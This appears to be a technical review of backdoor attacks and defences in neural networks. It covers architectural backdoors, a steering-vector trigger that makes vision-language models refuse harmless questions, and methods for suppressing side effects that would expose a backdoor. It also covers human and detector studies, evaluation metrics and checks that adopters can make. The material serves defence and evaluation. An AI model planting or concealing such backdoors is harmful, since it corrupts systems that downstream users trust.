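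Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, overcame both limits. They built detectors for any chosen pattern out of ordinary network operations and described 12 designs, which differ in how they detect the trigger, how the signal travels through the network and whether the attacker chooses the output. On CIFAR10, every design had a 100% attack success rate and no loss of clean performance. When the team trained clean and backdoored networks from the same random starting point, the finished weights were identical bit for bit. The median design needed nine extra lines of code and made the network 5.4% slower.

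An attacker can also use a compromised compiler or export tool to add a backdoor after training. The source code is then clean, and only the exported graph contains the extra branch. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey by Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), covers these attacks. It also reports that Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, has flagged public models on Hugging Face for architectural backdoors, but nobody has publicly shown that a trigger activates any of them. Guardian's total of about 352,000 findings includes other unsafe or suspicious issues, so it is not an estimate of how common architectural backdoors are.

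### One added vector in a vision-language model

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, extended the idea from classifiers to vision-language models. The attacker picks one layer and adds a fixed vector to its output whenever the trigger appears:

φ′(x) = φ(x) + T(x)·s

where

- φ(x) = the layer's normal representation of the input x
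- T(x) = 1 if the text contains the trigger, and 0 if it does not
- s = the fixed vector

Suppose the representation has only two numbers, with φ(x) = (0.4, 0.7) and s = (0.5, −0.3). When the trigger is present, the model adds s to φ(x), and the next layer receives (0.9, 0.4). Without the trigger, the model adds zero, and the next layer receives (0.4, 0.7), as it would in the original model.

Clean scores therefore stay the same on a benchmark of any size if no question contains the trigger. The attacker needs no extra training to achieve this, because the clean computation is the same by design. Fine-tuning doesn't change T, which has no trainable weights, but it could change how the later layers respond to s.

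In one experiment, Briglia and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions about pictures. They calculated s as the difference between a model's average representations of 32 prompts it refused and 32 ordinary ones. Adding s pushes the model towards refusing. When the trigger was in the question, Qwen3-VL refused 100% of the questions in two sets of picture questions, and LLaVA-1.5 refused 98.7% of one set and 99.8% of the other. They report no change in accuracy on clean questions.

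The attacker has to set the vector's strength carefully. When the team made it one and a half times as strong in LLaVA, the refusal rate on the first set fell from 98.7% to 12.9%, probably because a vector that strong disrupts the model's output. The team used the word "image" as the trigger, which people often include when they ask about a picture. Ordinary test questions containing that word would expose this backdoor immediately, so a real attacker would want a rarer trigger.

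The retrieval experiment used BLIP, a model that finds pictures to match a caption. The aim was to shift the top results from men towards women, or the reverse. The table below shows the results for the shift towards women, with the vector added at the sixth layer of the text encoder. The last column is a clean BLIP model's score for how well the top picture fits the caption.

| Strength of the vector | Top picture shows a woman | Top picture is the correct one | Fit between caption and top picture |
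|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 15.2% | 34.8% | 0.497 |
| 3 | 55.5% | 16.4% | 0.448 |
| 5 | 65.1% | 11.7% | 0.431 |
| 7 | 74.2% | 7.0% | 0.408 |
| 10 | 87.8% | 1.9% | 0.346 |

A successful attack necessarily loses some accuracy, because if a caption describes a picture of a man, any picture of a woman in first place is wrong. But accuracy falls faster than the attack's effect grows. Between strengths 5 and 10, the share of women in first place rises by about a third, while the share of correct pictures falls by more than four-fifths. At the end of the encoder, the strongest vector put a woman first every time and the correct picture first 0.0% of the time.

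Briglia and colleagues chose strength 5 at the sixth layer as the best compromise. They say the earliest layers largely preserve retrieval quality, but every setting they tried, in both directions, cut the share of correct pictures by more than half. Tests on clean captions would not reveal this loss, though people using the search system might notice it if the trigger came up often enough.

### What human reviewers noticed

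Briglia's team also tested whether people could find the backdoor by reading the code. They recruited 14 machine-learning practitioners: ten PhD students, one master's student and three people from industry. Each received a clean and an altered model-definition file for both Qwen3-VL and BLIP, and had 15 minutes to choose which version of each model they preferred. The alterations made up 1% to 1.5% of a file.

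Eight people preferred the altered version of Qwen3-VL, and ten preferred the altered version of BLIP. Their reasons included coding style and apparent extra features, and nobody raised a security concern. The team then warned them that there might be a backdoor, described how it would behave and gave them five more minutes. One person found the mechanism, but only in the Qwen3-VL file. Several others marked harmless code as suspicious.

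The researchers caution that so few participants cannot support broad statistical conclusions, and they present the study as qualitative evidence. The preferences are especially weak evidence. If all 14 participants had chosen by coin toss, a split at least as uneven as ten to four would occur about 18% of the time. The failure to find the backdoor after a warning is more telling, because participants had only the relevant files in front of them, whereas an adopter might have to search a whole repository and its dependencies. However, 20 minutes for four files is short for a security review.

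Reviewers detected backdoors somewhat more often in an earlier study by Langford and colleagues. The 11 participants knew that the files might contain backdoors and had two minutes per file. They identified the backdoor in 37% of reviews of altered files, but also suspected something in 10 of 25 reviews of clean files. One altered file used letters from other alphabets that look the same as a Latin "x". Only one of six reviewers found that backdoor, although the code editor displayed a warning about unusual characters. Childress and colleagues call the participants professional reviewers, but ten of the 11 were undergraduates or PhD candidates. This sample was also too small for meaningful statistics, as Langford's team acknowledges.

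Langford's team gave the same six altered files to two chatbots in January 2024. Google's Bard identified the backdoor in about half of them, and GPT-3.5 found almost none. Both models are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current coding model would do.

### Watching how representations change between layers

Briglia's team built a detector that monitors the model while it runs. In a clean model, the representations from consecutive layers tend to point in similar directions, and their cosine similarity follows a fairly regular pattern through the network. The added vector disturbs that pattern. The detector learns the normal similarity between each pair of consecutive layers from clean inputs only, then flags inputs that depart from it.

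For example, suppose the similarity between two layers is normally between 0.94 and 0.97. An input that lowered it to 0.80 would stand out, even if the model's answer looked reasonable.

| Model | Triggered inputs caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP, retrieval | 92.4% (1,386 of 1,500) | 9.93% |
| Qwen3-VL, refusal | 100% (500 of 500) | 2.6% |

The team chose a BLIP threshold that allowed about 10% false positives. Whether that rate is acceptable to an adopter depends on how rare triggers are in real use.

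An alert can also help locate the trigger. The team looked for the part of each flagged input that contributed most to the alert. That part was the trigger in 99.8% of cases on Qwen3-VL and 94.0% on BLIP. Removing it cancelled the alert in 98.2% of cases on Qwen3-VL and 87.8% on BLIP. An adopter who recovers a trigger this way can use it in other tests, such as swapping components.

The BLIP result needs one more control. The trigger was a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "o". Such a letter is rare in English text and might also disturb a clean model's representations. Running the same triggered captions through clean BLIP would show how many of the alerts were due to the backdoor, but the detection results don't include this comparison. This matters less for Qwen3-VL, where the trigger was an ordinary word.

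The detector can react only when someone uses the trigger, so a lack of alerts doesn't show that a model is clean. Both tests added a vector at a single layer, but Briglia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the detector could spread smaller changes over several layers, so that the similarity between any two successive layers doesn't drop very far. The attacker could also design the vector to keep successive layers similar while still changing the final output. The reported detection rates therefore apply to attackers who don't try to evade the detector.

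### Checks an adopter can make

The reviewers had to judge whether unfamiliar code was malicious. An adopter who has a trusted version of the same model has an easier job, because they only need to find what differs. Suppose the adopter finds a repository offering a faster version of Qwen3-VL.

People who download a model should start by refusing remote code. Hugging Face's model-loading library has a setting, trust_remote_code, that lets it run code supplied with a download. Many legitimate models require the setting, including Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision-instruct, so the requirement alone is not suspicious, but it doesn't mean anyone has checked the code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) describes how users trust the platform's settings, the platform trusts contributors to publish safely, and contributors depend on the platform to isolate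 and verify code.

Leaving the setting off does not block code that arrives another way, such as in a Python package from GitHub or one of a project's dependencies. Running the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, limits what malicious code can do to the machine, but a backdoored model still produces wrong answers there.

The most useful step is to load the supplier's weights into a trusted implementation, here the standard Qwen3-VL code from its original source. This removes the trigger check, which was in the supplier's code. The adopter should use strict loading, so that the software reports anything in the weights file that has no matching entry in the trusted model, and anything the model needs that the file lacks. Briglia's attack stores the vector s with the weights, so strict loading might reveal it as an unexpected entry. The weights file should be in a format that can hold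 only numbers, because some model formats can carry executable code.

If clean performance drops after this step, the supplier's version may depend on a change to the architecture, which the adopter has to examine. If performance stays the same, the adopter can discard the supplied code. Any backdoors in the learned weights will remain, so the adopter still needs to run the other tests.

An adopter who needs the supplier's code, perhaps for its speed, should compare it line by line with the exact upstream release it came from. In Briglia's study, that would have cut the reading to the 1% to 1.5% of each file that had changed. The comparison should include configuration files, input processing and dependencies, even if the publisher has signed them. It should also compare character codes, so that look-alike letters show up as differences. A published paper is not a good enough baseline, because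 even PyTorch's own version of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, differs from the network in the original paper, as Langford and colleagues point out.

The adopter can also run the same weights through both the supplier's code and the trusted code on a large, varied set of inputs and compare the outputs. The outputs should match except for small rounding differences. Agreement on clean inputs is only weak evidence that the supplier's code is safe, but an input that produces a clear disagreement may well contain the trigger.

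If the supplier provides an exported graph, the adopter should export the trusted model with the same tools and compare the two graphs, looking for operations or connections that appear in only one. Langford's team recommends checking the graph after all optimisation steps, because a compiler can add a backdoor late in the process. Torchviz, a common viewer, displays only the parts of a network that have trainable weights, so it would not show most architectural backdoors. Childress and colleagues also recommend allowing only approved operations in a graph, since some graph formats can include operations that run commands on the adopter's machine when the model loads.

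When a new architecture has no trusted version to compare with, Langford and colleagues advise tracing the few places where an attacker can interpret the data without knowing the trained weights: the raw input, the output and any frozen embeddings. Briglia's trigger check, for example, reads the numbers that stand for the words in the prompt. A language model normally uses these numbers for little besides looking up embeddings, so any other use needs an explanation. Unusual connections don't prove that a model has a backdoor, since Langford's team found that part of the graph of YOLOv5, a harmless and widely used object detector, looks much like one.

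Software can do some of this tracing. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) presents the Batch Isolation Checker, which traces, without running the model, how data can flow through it. The checker is designed to catch backdoors that let one user read or change another user's results when a server processes their requests together. A check of this type can rule out a specific forbidden flow, but it won't find a backdoor that corrupts only the attacker's own request.

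A matching graph doesn't rule out a backdoor added when the adopter compiles the model. Childress and colleagues describe an attack, ImpNet, that inserts its trigger check during compilation, so both the source code and the original graph are clean. The adopter therefore needs to build the deployed version with a compiler from a trusted source and repeat the graph comparison whenever the compiler or export tool changes.

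## Measuring clean accuracy, controllability and stealth

Adopters get most of what they can learn about an attack from the results tables in the paper that introduced it. Those tables usually support claims that the backdoored model still performs its intended task, that the attacker gets the chosen output, and that nobody would notice the backdoor. Each claim depends on a comparison, so readers need to know what the numbers are compared with.

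### BadVSFM's clean scores

Zhang, Sun and colleagues follow good practice in evaluating BadVSFM: they report two clean scores and test three types of prompt for each main attack. The table shows their figures on DAVIS with the patch trigger. "Ordinary poisoning" is the BadNets method that nearly failed on SAM 2. J&F is a second segmentation score that also accounts for the mask's outline.

| Prompt | Score | Clean model | Ordinary poisoning | BadVSFM | BadVSFM's loss against clean |
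|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | mIoU | 0.642 | 0.425 | 0.556 | 13% |
| Click | J&F | 0.526 | 0.256 | 0.377 | 28% |
| Box | mIoU | 0.902 | 0.781 | 0.852 | 6% |
| Box | J&F | 0.729 | 0.455 | 0.586 | 20% |
| Outline | mIoU | 0.909 | 0.887 | 0.895 | 2% |
| Outline | J&F | 0.740 | 0.628 | 0.643 | 13% |

The team describes the losses as small. It calls the click results with another trigger, a blended texture, "close to the clean model", although mIoU was 7% lower and J&F 22% lower. BadVSFM scores higher than ordinary poisoning in every row, but the comparison with the clean model matters more because an adopter is choosing between a suspect model and a clean one.

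Ordinary poisoning altered only 5% of the training frames and barely planted a backdoor, yet the model lost a third of its mIoU and half of its J&F with a click. The altered frames may have caused these losses, or five passes of fine-tuning may have caused them whatever the frames contained. The team trained a clean reference model for the same number of passes, but the paper doesn't specify whether the clean results come from that model or from SAM 2 as Meta released it. If they come from Meta's release, the last column mixes the effects of the backdoor and fine-tuning.

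On LVOS, a collection of longer videos, the clean model's mIoU with a box prompt was 0.607, while ordinary poisoning reached 0.749 and BadVSFM reached 0.875. It isn't obvious how a backdoor could make a segmenter 44% better. Using a box instead of a click also barely helped the clean model on LVOS, raising its score from 0.600 to 0.607, but on DAVIS it raised the score from 0.642 to 0.902. The attacked models may have trained on LVOS videos when the clean one had not, or the clean model's reported scores may be wrong. Either way, the comparison can't establish that the backdoor didn't reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

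The DAVIS results are similarly puzzling. When the team fine-tuned the backdoored model on a tenth of the clean training data, its mIoU with a click rose to 0.784, well above the clean model's, but its J&F rose only to 0.470, still below the clean model's. Whether the fine-tuned model appears better or worse than the clean one therefore depends on which score a reader sees.

A gap of 0.03 or 0.04 in mIoU between two triggers could be noise. BadVSFM's default setting has an mIoU of 0.556 in the main results, but only 0.51 to 0.53 in the experiments that vary the loss weights, even though those experiments include the same default.

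### What J&F measures

J&F is the average of two scores:

J&F = (J + F) / 2

J is the same as mIoU. F combines precision, the share of the predicted pixels that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct pixels that the model found:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the DAVIS benchmark, F measures only how well the outlines of the two masks match. If a model finds most of an object but draws its edge badly, J is high and F is low. This matters in surgery, for example, where the edge may separate a tumour from healthy tissue.

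The formula printed in the BadVSFM paper instead computes precision and recall over whole masks. In the earlier example, the object covers 100 pixels and the model marks 80, of which 60 are correct. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F is 0.67, while J is 0.50. Under this formula, F equals 2J/(1 + J) in every frame, which is never lower than J, so the J&F score could not be lower than mIoU. However, J&F is lower than mIoU in every row of the paper's main results on both datasets.

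The team most likely computed the outline score, F, but printed the wrong formula. If so, F is twice J&F minus mIoU. With a click on DAVIS, F would then have fallen by 52%, from 0.410 in the clean model to 0.198 in the backdoored one, while mIoU fell by only 13%. The backdoored model would still find roughly the right region but draw its outline much less accurately.

### Different targets and prompts

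Controllability is how reliably the attacker gets only the chosen output across targets, prompts and tasks. BadVSFM tested two targets with the patch trigger on DAVIS: an empty mask and a circle in the centre of the frame.

| Prompt | Empty mask: share of frames | Circle: average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 93.0% | 42.0% |
| Box | 92.2% | 38.0% |
| Outline | 48.3% | 14.7% |

The paper labels both columns "attack success rate", but a count of frames and an average overlap can't be compared directly. The frame count is also strict, since a frame with one stray pixel counts as a failure.

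An average overlap of 42% could result from very different attacks. The model might draw a perfect circle in 42% of frames and miss it completely in the rest. Or it might draw a circle in the right place in every frame, but with only 65% of the correct radius, since 0.65² is about 0.42. An attacker might be satisfied with the second result but not the first. Reporting the share of frames whose overlap exceeds a stated threshold, such as 90%, would help readers distinguish these cases.

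The circle also needs a control, because people usually film objects near the middle of the frame, where a clean model's mask could overlap it. The circle covers about 6% of a widescreen picture. If a clean model correctly outlines an object that contains the whole circle and has twice its area, the overlap is 50%, which is higher than the attack's score. The paper reports how often the clean model returns an empty mask, but not how much its masks overlap the circle.

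The more specific target also reduced clean performance more. With a click, mIoU was 0.506 for the model trained to draw a circle and 0.556 for the one trained to return an empty mask. J&F was 0.291 and 0.377, respectively, which puts the circle model's J&F 45% below the clean model's. Claims that attackers can make a model draw any shape, if based on the empty mask's success rate, should also account for this larger loss.

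Averaging over prompts would hide how much the attack's success depends on the user's input. Compared with a click, an outline roughly halved success with the empty mask and cut it by about two-thirds with the circle. An attacker who trains the model can raise success above 48.3% by poisoning more of the training frames. When the team increased the poisoned share from 2% to 15%, success with an outline rose from 47.2% to 74.3%, while clean mIoU hardly moved.

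Evidence for the "nothing else" part of the definition is harder to find in results tables. The relevant measurements are how often the model gives the attacker's output on clean inputs and what happens to objects the attacker didn't mean to affect. SAM 2, for example, shares its frame embeddings between objects, so a trigger that corrupts those embeddings would probably erase every object the user is tracking, rather than only the one pedestrian the attacker wanted to remove.

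### Backdoor complications on other tasks

An attacker who backdoors a shared component for one task can't stop adopters from using it for another. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *The Ripple Effect*, call the side effects on these other tasks backdoor complications. They planted backdoors in four language models, including BERT and GPT-2, for judging film reviews. The trigger was a word such as "Trump" at the start of the text, and the target label was "negative" in some versions and "positive" in others. They then removed the head, froze the model and trained new heads on clean data for unrelated tasks, as an adopter would.

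One of the new tasks was to sort encyclopaedia entries into 14 kinds, such as companies, athletes and plants. With a backdoored BERT whose target was "negative", the new head classified 6.09% of the clean entries as animals, and 99.88% when the team replaced the first word of each entry with the trigger. With a backdoored BERT whose target was "positive", the head classified 80.84% of the entries with the trigger as albums.

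In both cases, the attacker no longer controlled the trigger's effect, because each new head gave triggered texts whatever label it had learned for the region where the backdoor puts their embeddings. Complications can also make a backdoor less stealthy, because a user who sees an article about a politician labeled "animal" may start to investigate.

The team measures the size of a complication by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

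D = sum over the classes of P × log(P / Q)

Here P is the share of triggered inputs that receive a class and Q is the share of clean inputs that receive it. If the trigger changes nothing, D is zero. In one two-class test, a larger model split clean tweets 50% to 50% and triggered tweets 98.8% to 1.2%, so

D = 0.988 × log(0.988 / 0.5) + 0.012 × log(0.012 / 0.5) = 0.63

For the entries reclassified as animals, D was 2.79. In both cases almost every input ended up in one class, but D can't exceed 0.69 when there are two equally common classes. Scores from tasks with different numbers of classes therefore shouldn't be ranked against each other. D also compares only the total number of inputs in each class. If a trigger made a model label every cat a dog and every dog a cat in a balanced test set, D would be zero although every answer was wrong. Counting the inputs whose label changes would catch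 this.

Complications were common but not universal. With BART, another of the four models, D on a set of medical texts was 1.316 when the backdoor's target was "negative" and 0.003 when it was "positive". Complications also appeared in one image experiment, where a trigger planted in a classifier of everyday objects raised the share of house-number images read as a 9 from 4% to 43%.

An attacker can train most of these side effects away. Zhang, Shen and colleagues add several other tasks to the backdoor's training, with the trigger in the text but the correct label left in place. The attacker minimises

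L = α·L_b + (1 − α)·(average of L_c over the other tasks)

where

- L_b = the error on the attacked task, including its triggered examples
- L_c = the error on one of the other tasks, when its inputs contain the trigger and should still receive their correct labels

The model learns to respond to the trigger only when the text resembles the attacked task. Using four extra tasks was enough to reduce complications on ten other tasks that the attacker had not used. With BERT and the target label "negative", D on shop product descriptions fell from 0.964 to 0.001. The attack's success rate on the attacked task stayed above 99%.

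The method lowered GPT-2's clean accuracy on film reviews by up to 4.4 points. A few complications also grew, including one for T5 on tweets about disasters, where D rose from 0.15 to 0.41. On a second collection of film reviews, which the attacker had not trained on, the attack's success rate ranged from 61.5% to 96.1%. The near-perfect rate was measured on the attacker's own dataset, so the attack may be weaker for an adopter who does the same task with different data.

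*Backdoor Complications* (2026) presents a method of the same kind, the Complication-Suppressed Backdoor Attack (CSBA). The paper covers three language models and 15 datasets, and includes backdoors aimed at several tasks at once. It reports that CSBA suppresses complications on unseen tasks while keeping attack success nearly perfect. If a suspected trigger makes outputs on an unrelated task collapse into one class, that is strong evidence of a backdoor, but the absence of a collapse doesn't rule one out, because the attacker may have suppressed it.

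### Four kinds of stealth

Papers often call an attack stealthy based on a single measurement, usually of how faint the trigger is. In a typical case, Zhang, Wang and colleagues report an average SSIM image similarity of 0.976 for INACTIVE, along with a 99.09% success rate. But a reviewer could also notice a backdoor in the embeddings, the weights or code, or the model's behaviour on other tasks.

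| What might give the backdoor away | A quantity to report | What that quantity can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger in the input | Perceptual distance between the clean and triggered input | Everything inside the model |
| The shift in embeddings | How well clean and triggered embeddings separate | Shifts in a layer nobody measured |
| The change in weights | How strongly single channels react to the trigger or amplify their input | A backdoor in the code |
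| The change in code | Lines and graph operations that differ from a trusted version | A backdoor in the weights |
| Behaviour on other tasks | Share of labels that change when the trigger is added, against a clean model | Tasks nobody tried |

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen et al., 2026) measured the first three of these for ten attacks on image classifiers. The table below gives some of its results for ResNet18 on CIFAR10. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to a person. The silhouette score is close to 1 when clean and triggered inputs form separate groups in the model and close to 0 when the groups overlap. The last column gives an upper bound on how much any one channel (a single feature detector in the network) can amplify a change in its input.

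| Model | Attack success rate | Visibility of the trigger (LPIPS) | Separation of embeddings (silhouette) | Amplification by a channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | – | – | 6.09 |
| BadNets | 100% | 0.0044 | 0.507 | 6.59 |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 0.0002 | 0.500 | 9.42 |
| Adap-Patch | 92.2% | 0.0120 | 0.050 | 9.91 |
| Grond | 92.9% | 0.0029 | 0.435 | 3.60 |

BppAttack slightly reduces the number of colour levels in a picture, and its trigger is by far the hardest to see. BadNets uses a crude patch, yet inside the model BppAttack's triggered pictures are about as clearly separated from clean ones as those of BadNets, and BppAttack's weights are further from normal. Adap-Patch succeeds in its aim of mixing triggered and clean embeddings, but its trigger is the most visible of the four. Grond limits its effect on the weights.

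Grond's score of 3.60 also shows a weakness in how researchers measure stealth. Tajalli and colleagues treat zero as the ideal, so they count a lower score as stealthier. But the clean model scored 6.09, and a score so far below that could itself attract attention. A better measure would be the distance from a clean model's score in either direction.

Across 76 combinations of attack, dataset and amount of poison, the team checked whether different stealth measures ranked the attacks in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means identical orders, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite orders. Measures of trigger visibility agreed fairly well with each other, with an average correlation of 0.69. The average was −0.09 between visibility and embedding measures, and −0.28 between visibility and weight measures. Embedding and weight measures agreed moderately, at 0.42. The 76 combinations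 reuse the same ten attacks, so they are not independent evidence, but nothing in them supports inferring one kind of stealth from another.

A likely reason for the negative figure is that a faint trigger barely changes the picture, so some part of the network has to amplify that change to produce a different label. That part then looks unusual. An attacker who writes the backdoor into the code avoids this problem, but anyone who compares the code with a trusted version can find the backdoor.

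Even within one kind of stealth, the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two attacks. The BadNets patch changes a few pixels a great deal, while the Blend attack changes every pixel slightly. BadNets is more visible when measured by the largest change to any pixel (0.81 against 0.19), but Blend is more visible when measured by the overall change (4.92 against 2.84). The patch also scores better on SSIM, at 0.956, although a person would see it at once. That score is not far below INACTIVE's average on other pictures, so a high SSIM alone doesn't show that a trigger is invisible.

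Averages can hide a backdoor in the weights too. The DFBA attack puts its backdoor in one channel per layer. It scored 413 on CIFAR10 when measured by the largest reaction of any channel to the trigger, while no other attack scored above 15. But it scored only 10.2 on a measure averaged over the channels of the last convolutional layer, below BadNets at 16.2. Readers therefore need to know whether a reported figure is a maximum or an average.

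Failed attacks leave the fewest traces. With very little poisoned data on the Imagenette dataset, BppAttack succeeded on 1.02% of images, and its trigger hardly affected any channel. With more poisoned data, it succeeded on 73.6%, and the strongest channel reaction was 150 times as large. Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without the attacks that succeeded less than 60% of the time, and then without those below 80%. BppAttack remained the stealthiest in trigger, Adap-Patch in embeddings and Grond in weights. At the 80% threshold, however, the results for Adap-Patch and Grond rested on one combination each.

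All these measurements require the trigger, and most require access to the model's internals. They are useful for judging a published claim, but someone who has just downloaded a model and has no suspected trigger can't run them. The silhouette score may also overstate how separate the groups are, because the team calculated it on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, and the method that draws such maps can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

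### Benchmarks that cover several architectures

A benchmark makes results comparable by fixing what would otherwise vary from paper to paper. Tajalli's team released one that stores every attack in the same form: the model, the clean and poisoned data, a record of which samples are poisoned, the original and target labels, the random seed and the settings. Each measure can then be computed from these regardless of how the attack works. The release includes the backdoored ResNet18 models and poisoned data for three of the four datasets, so readers can recompute the numbers.

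The team also trained most of the attacks on VGG16, an older convolutional network, and on ViT-Small, a transformer. These are some of the attack success rates on CIFAR10:

| Attack | ResNet18 | VGG16 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| WaNet, a slight warp | 98.5% | 99.4% | 22.1% |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 59.5% | 3.5% |
| Adap-Blend | 53.9% | 64.6% | 83.5% |
| Grond | 92.9% | 85.0% | 100% |

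BppAttack was one of the strongest attacks on ResNet18 but weak on ViT-Small, so testing only one of them would have given a misleading picture. The difference may not be due to architecture alone. The clean ViT-Small had an accuracy of only 80.6%, against 94.7% for the clean ResNet18, and a better-trained transformer might have learned the backdoor too. Rankings by embedding separation were fairly similar for the two convolutional networks, with an agreement of 0.73 on a scale like the one above, but less similar for ResNet18 and the transformer, at 0.35.

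This benchmark has two large gaps for modular systems. Its weight measures rely on the channels of convolutional networks, and it does not apply them to transformers, although CLIP, SAM 2 and most other recent encoders are transformers. It also tests only complete classifiers, so it can't show whether a backdoor in one component survives when an adopter trains the rest.

TrojAI, a US government programme that sets public challenges in detecting backdoored models, covers some of what weight-based benchmarks omit. According to the survey by Childress and colleagues, its Round 15 was the first public benchmark to distribute exported graphs with hidden branches and no poisoned weights. Every entrant works on the same files, so detectors for architectural backdoors can be compared directly. They add that backdoors that are inserted by a compiler, spread over several branches or reactivated by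 fine-tuning remain largely untested.

A benchmark's difficulty depends on the attacks it includes. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, finds that these evaluations often rely on outdated attacks, easy datasets and weak assumptions about the attacker, and that published results may substantially overstate how well defences work. An adopter should therefore check which attacks a benchmark includes, and how old they are, before relying on a good score.

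### Repeated runs and what to report

Training involves chance, such as in the starting weights and the order of the data, so a single run can be misleading. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) reports averages over runs with their spread, which is sometimes more important than the average. After the existing defence CBD was applied, the BadNets attack succeeded 0.11% of the time, give or take 0.04 points, and the Blend attack 16.51%, give or take 22.55 points.

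The individual runs may all have been far from 16.51%. Three runs with success rates of 0.5%, 1% and 48% would have almost exactly that average and spread. With those rates, a team that ran the experiment once would probably have reported that the defence works, but could have reported that it fails. *DSBA* (2026), which presents an attack on image encoders, gives the average of five independent runs for each experiment. This is better than reporting one run, but readers also need the spread.

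A small test set also makes the measured success rate less certain. In the first road-sign example, the 95% success rate came from only 200 photographs, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 97%. For video, the calculation should count each whole video as one test. The frames of one video show the same object, so counting them as separate tests would make the interval far too narrow.

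Which uncertainty matters depends on the question. A claim that an attack or defence works in general needs evidence from several training runs. An adopter vetting one downloaded file can't rerun the publisher's training and mainly needs enough test inputs, but should repeat any training they do themselves.

The table lists what a results section should contain before a reader relies on it, with BadVSFM as the worked case.

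| What to report | Why it matters | In the BadVSFM results |
|---|---|---|
| A matched clean reference, with the same starting weights, data and number of passes but no triggers | Separates the cost of the backdoor from the cost of fine-tuning | A clean row, but of uncertain origin |
| A trigger-only control: the same triggered inputs, scored the same way, on a clean model | Shows how much of the "success" needs no backdoor | Given for the empty mask, missing for the circle |
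| Repeated runs, with intervals | Shows whether a difference is larger than chance | Single figures, and the default setting varies between experiments |
| Every prompt type, listed separately | Shows where the attacker loses control | Complete in the main results; only a click for natural objects such as a traffic cone |
| Results after the adopter's own training | Shows whether the claim applies to the system that will be deployed | Given for fine-tuning on 1%, 5% and 10% of the clean data |

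## Detecting a backdoored component or a triggered input

Most measurements of stealth require the trigger, which an adopter rarely has. Detectors are designed to work without it, but they differ in what they detect and what they require.

| Question | What the defender must hold | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this component backdoored? | The weights and a set of clean inputs, usually without labels. Some methods also need a clean reference model. | Anyone who downloads the component, but not someone who uses it through a web service |
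| Is this input triggered? | The input and a way to run the encoder on it. Some methods also need clean data for training or for setting a threshold. | Anyone who runs the encoder |
| Is this training sample poisoned? | The training data and a model trained on them. Some methods also need labels. | The developer who collected the data, and adopters for their own fine-tuning data |

Someone who has downloaded an encoder can scan it before deployment and check inputs afterwards, but usually can't check the data its publisher used. Two rates matter for both checks. The detection rate is the share of backdoored components or triggered inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean components or inputs that it flags.

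### Trigger inversion with and without labels

Trigger inversion searches for a trigger the defender has never seen. The defender adds a random patch to many clean pictures, then repeatedly adjusts it so that the model gives the same output for all of them while the patch covers as little of each picture as possible. A clean model usually needs a large patch, while a small one is enough for a backdoored model because it has already learned to respond to one.

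Neural Cleanse, an early scanner for classifiers, searches for the smallest patch that makes inputs receive a given label. It repeats the search for every label and flags the model if the patch for one label is much smaller than the rest. An encoder has no labels to search over. The adopter could add a head and scan the resulting classifier, but this works only if the head's task includes the attacker's target.

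*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) shows that scanning a classifier can miss a backdoor in its encoder. They trained three classifier heads on an encoder whose backdoor targeted a house-number digit, then scanned each classifier with Neural Cleanse, which flags anomaly scores above 2. The digit classifier scored 2.18, but the classifiers for everyday objects and traffic signs scored 1.23 and 1.49, so the scanner missed the backdoor in both. A second scanner, ABS, missed it in the same two cases. An adopter who uses CLIP without a trained head has no classifier to scan.

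### How DECREE scans an encoder

Feng's team designed DECREE to scan the encoder directly, using the similarity of embeddings instead of a label. They had measured this similarity among 1,024 CIFAR10 pictures. Adding the trigger raised the average cosine similarity from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one. The increase was larger in the backdoored encoder because the attack had made it map all triggered pictures to nearly the same embedding.

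DECREE looks for the smallest patch that has this effect. Let t be the patch's pattern and m a mask, with a value for each pixel between 0 (unchanged) and 1 (replaced by the pattern). The altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·t

and the search minimises

the sum of m over all pixels, while the average similarity between the embeddings of altered pictures stays above 0.99

The paper prints the mask with the opposite meaning, so the smallest mask would cover the whole picture, but its description matches the version here. DECREE then divides the patch's size by the largest possible size and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. For example, a solid 10-by-10-pixel patch covers about 0.098 of a 32-by-32 picture.

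Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 333 backdoored encoders and 111 clean ones. It detected 330 of the backdoored encoders (99.1%) and wrongly flagged two of the clean ones (1.8%). All three misses were CLIP encoders whose target was a caption instead of a picture. The team suggests that triggered embeddings cluster less tightly in these encoders because several captions can describe the same target. DECREE also separated clean from backdoored encoders when the team searched for triggers using pictures from outside the pretraining data, as most adopters would have to.

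These are good results for the attacks DECREE was built to find. The evaluation included only highly effective backdoors, with an attack success rate of at least 99% where the target was an image, and the triggers were patches that were the same in every image. With 111 clean encoders, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.5% to 6%.

DECREE's false positive rate matters to an adopter who scans many encoders. If 10 of 1,000 encoders on a public hub are backdoored, a scan at DECREE's measured rates would flag all or nearly all of them, along with about 18 clean encoders. About one in three flagged encoders would then be backdoored.

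### Attacks that evade DECREE

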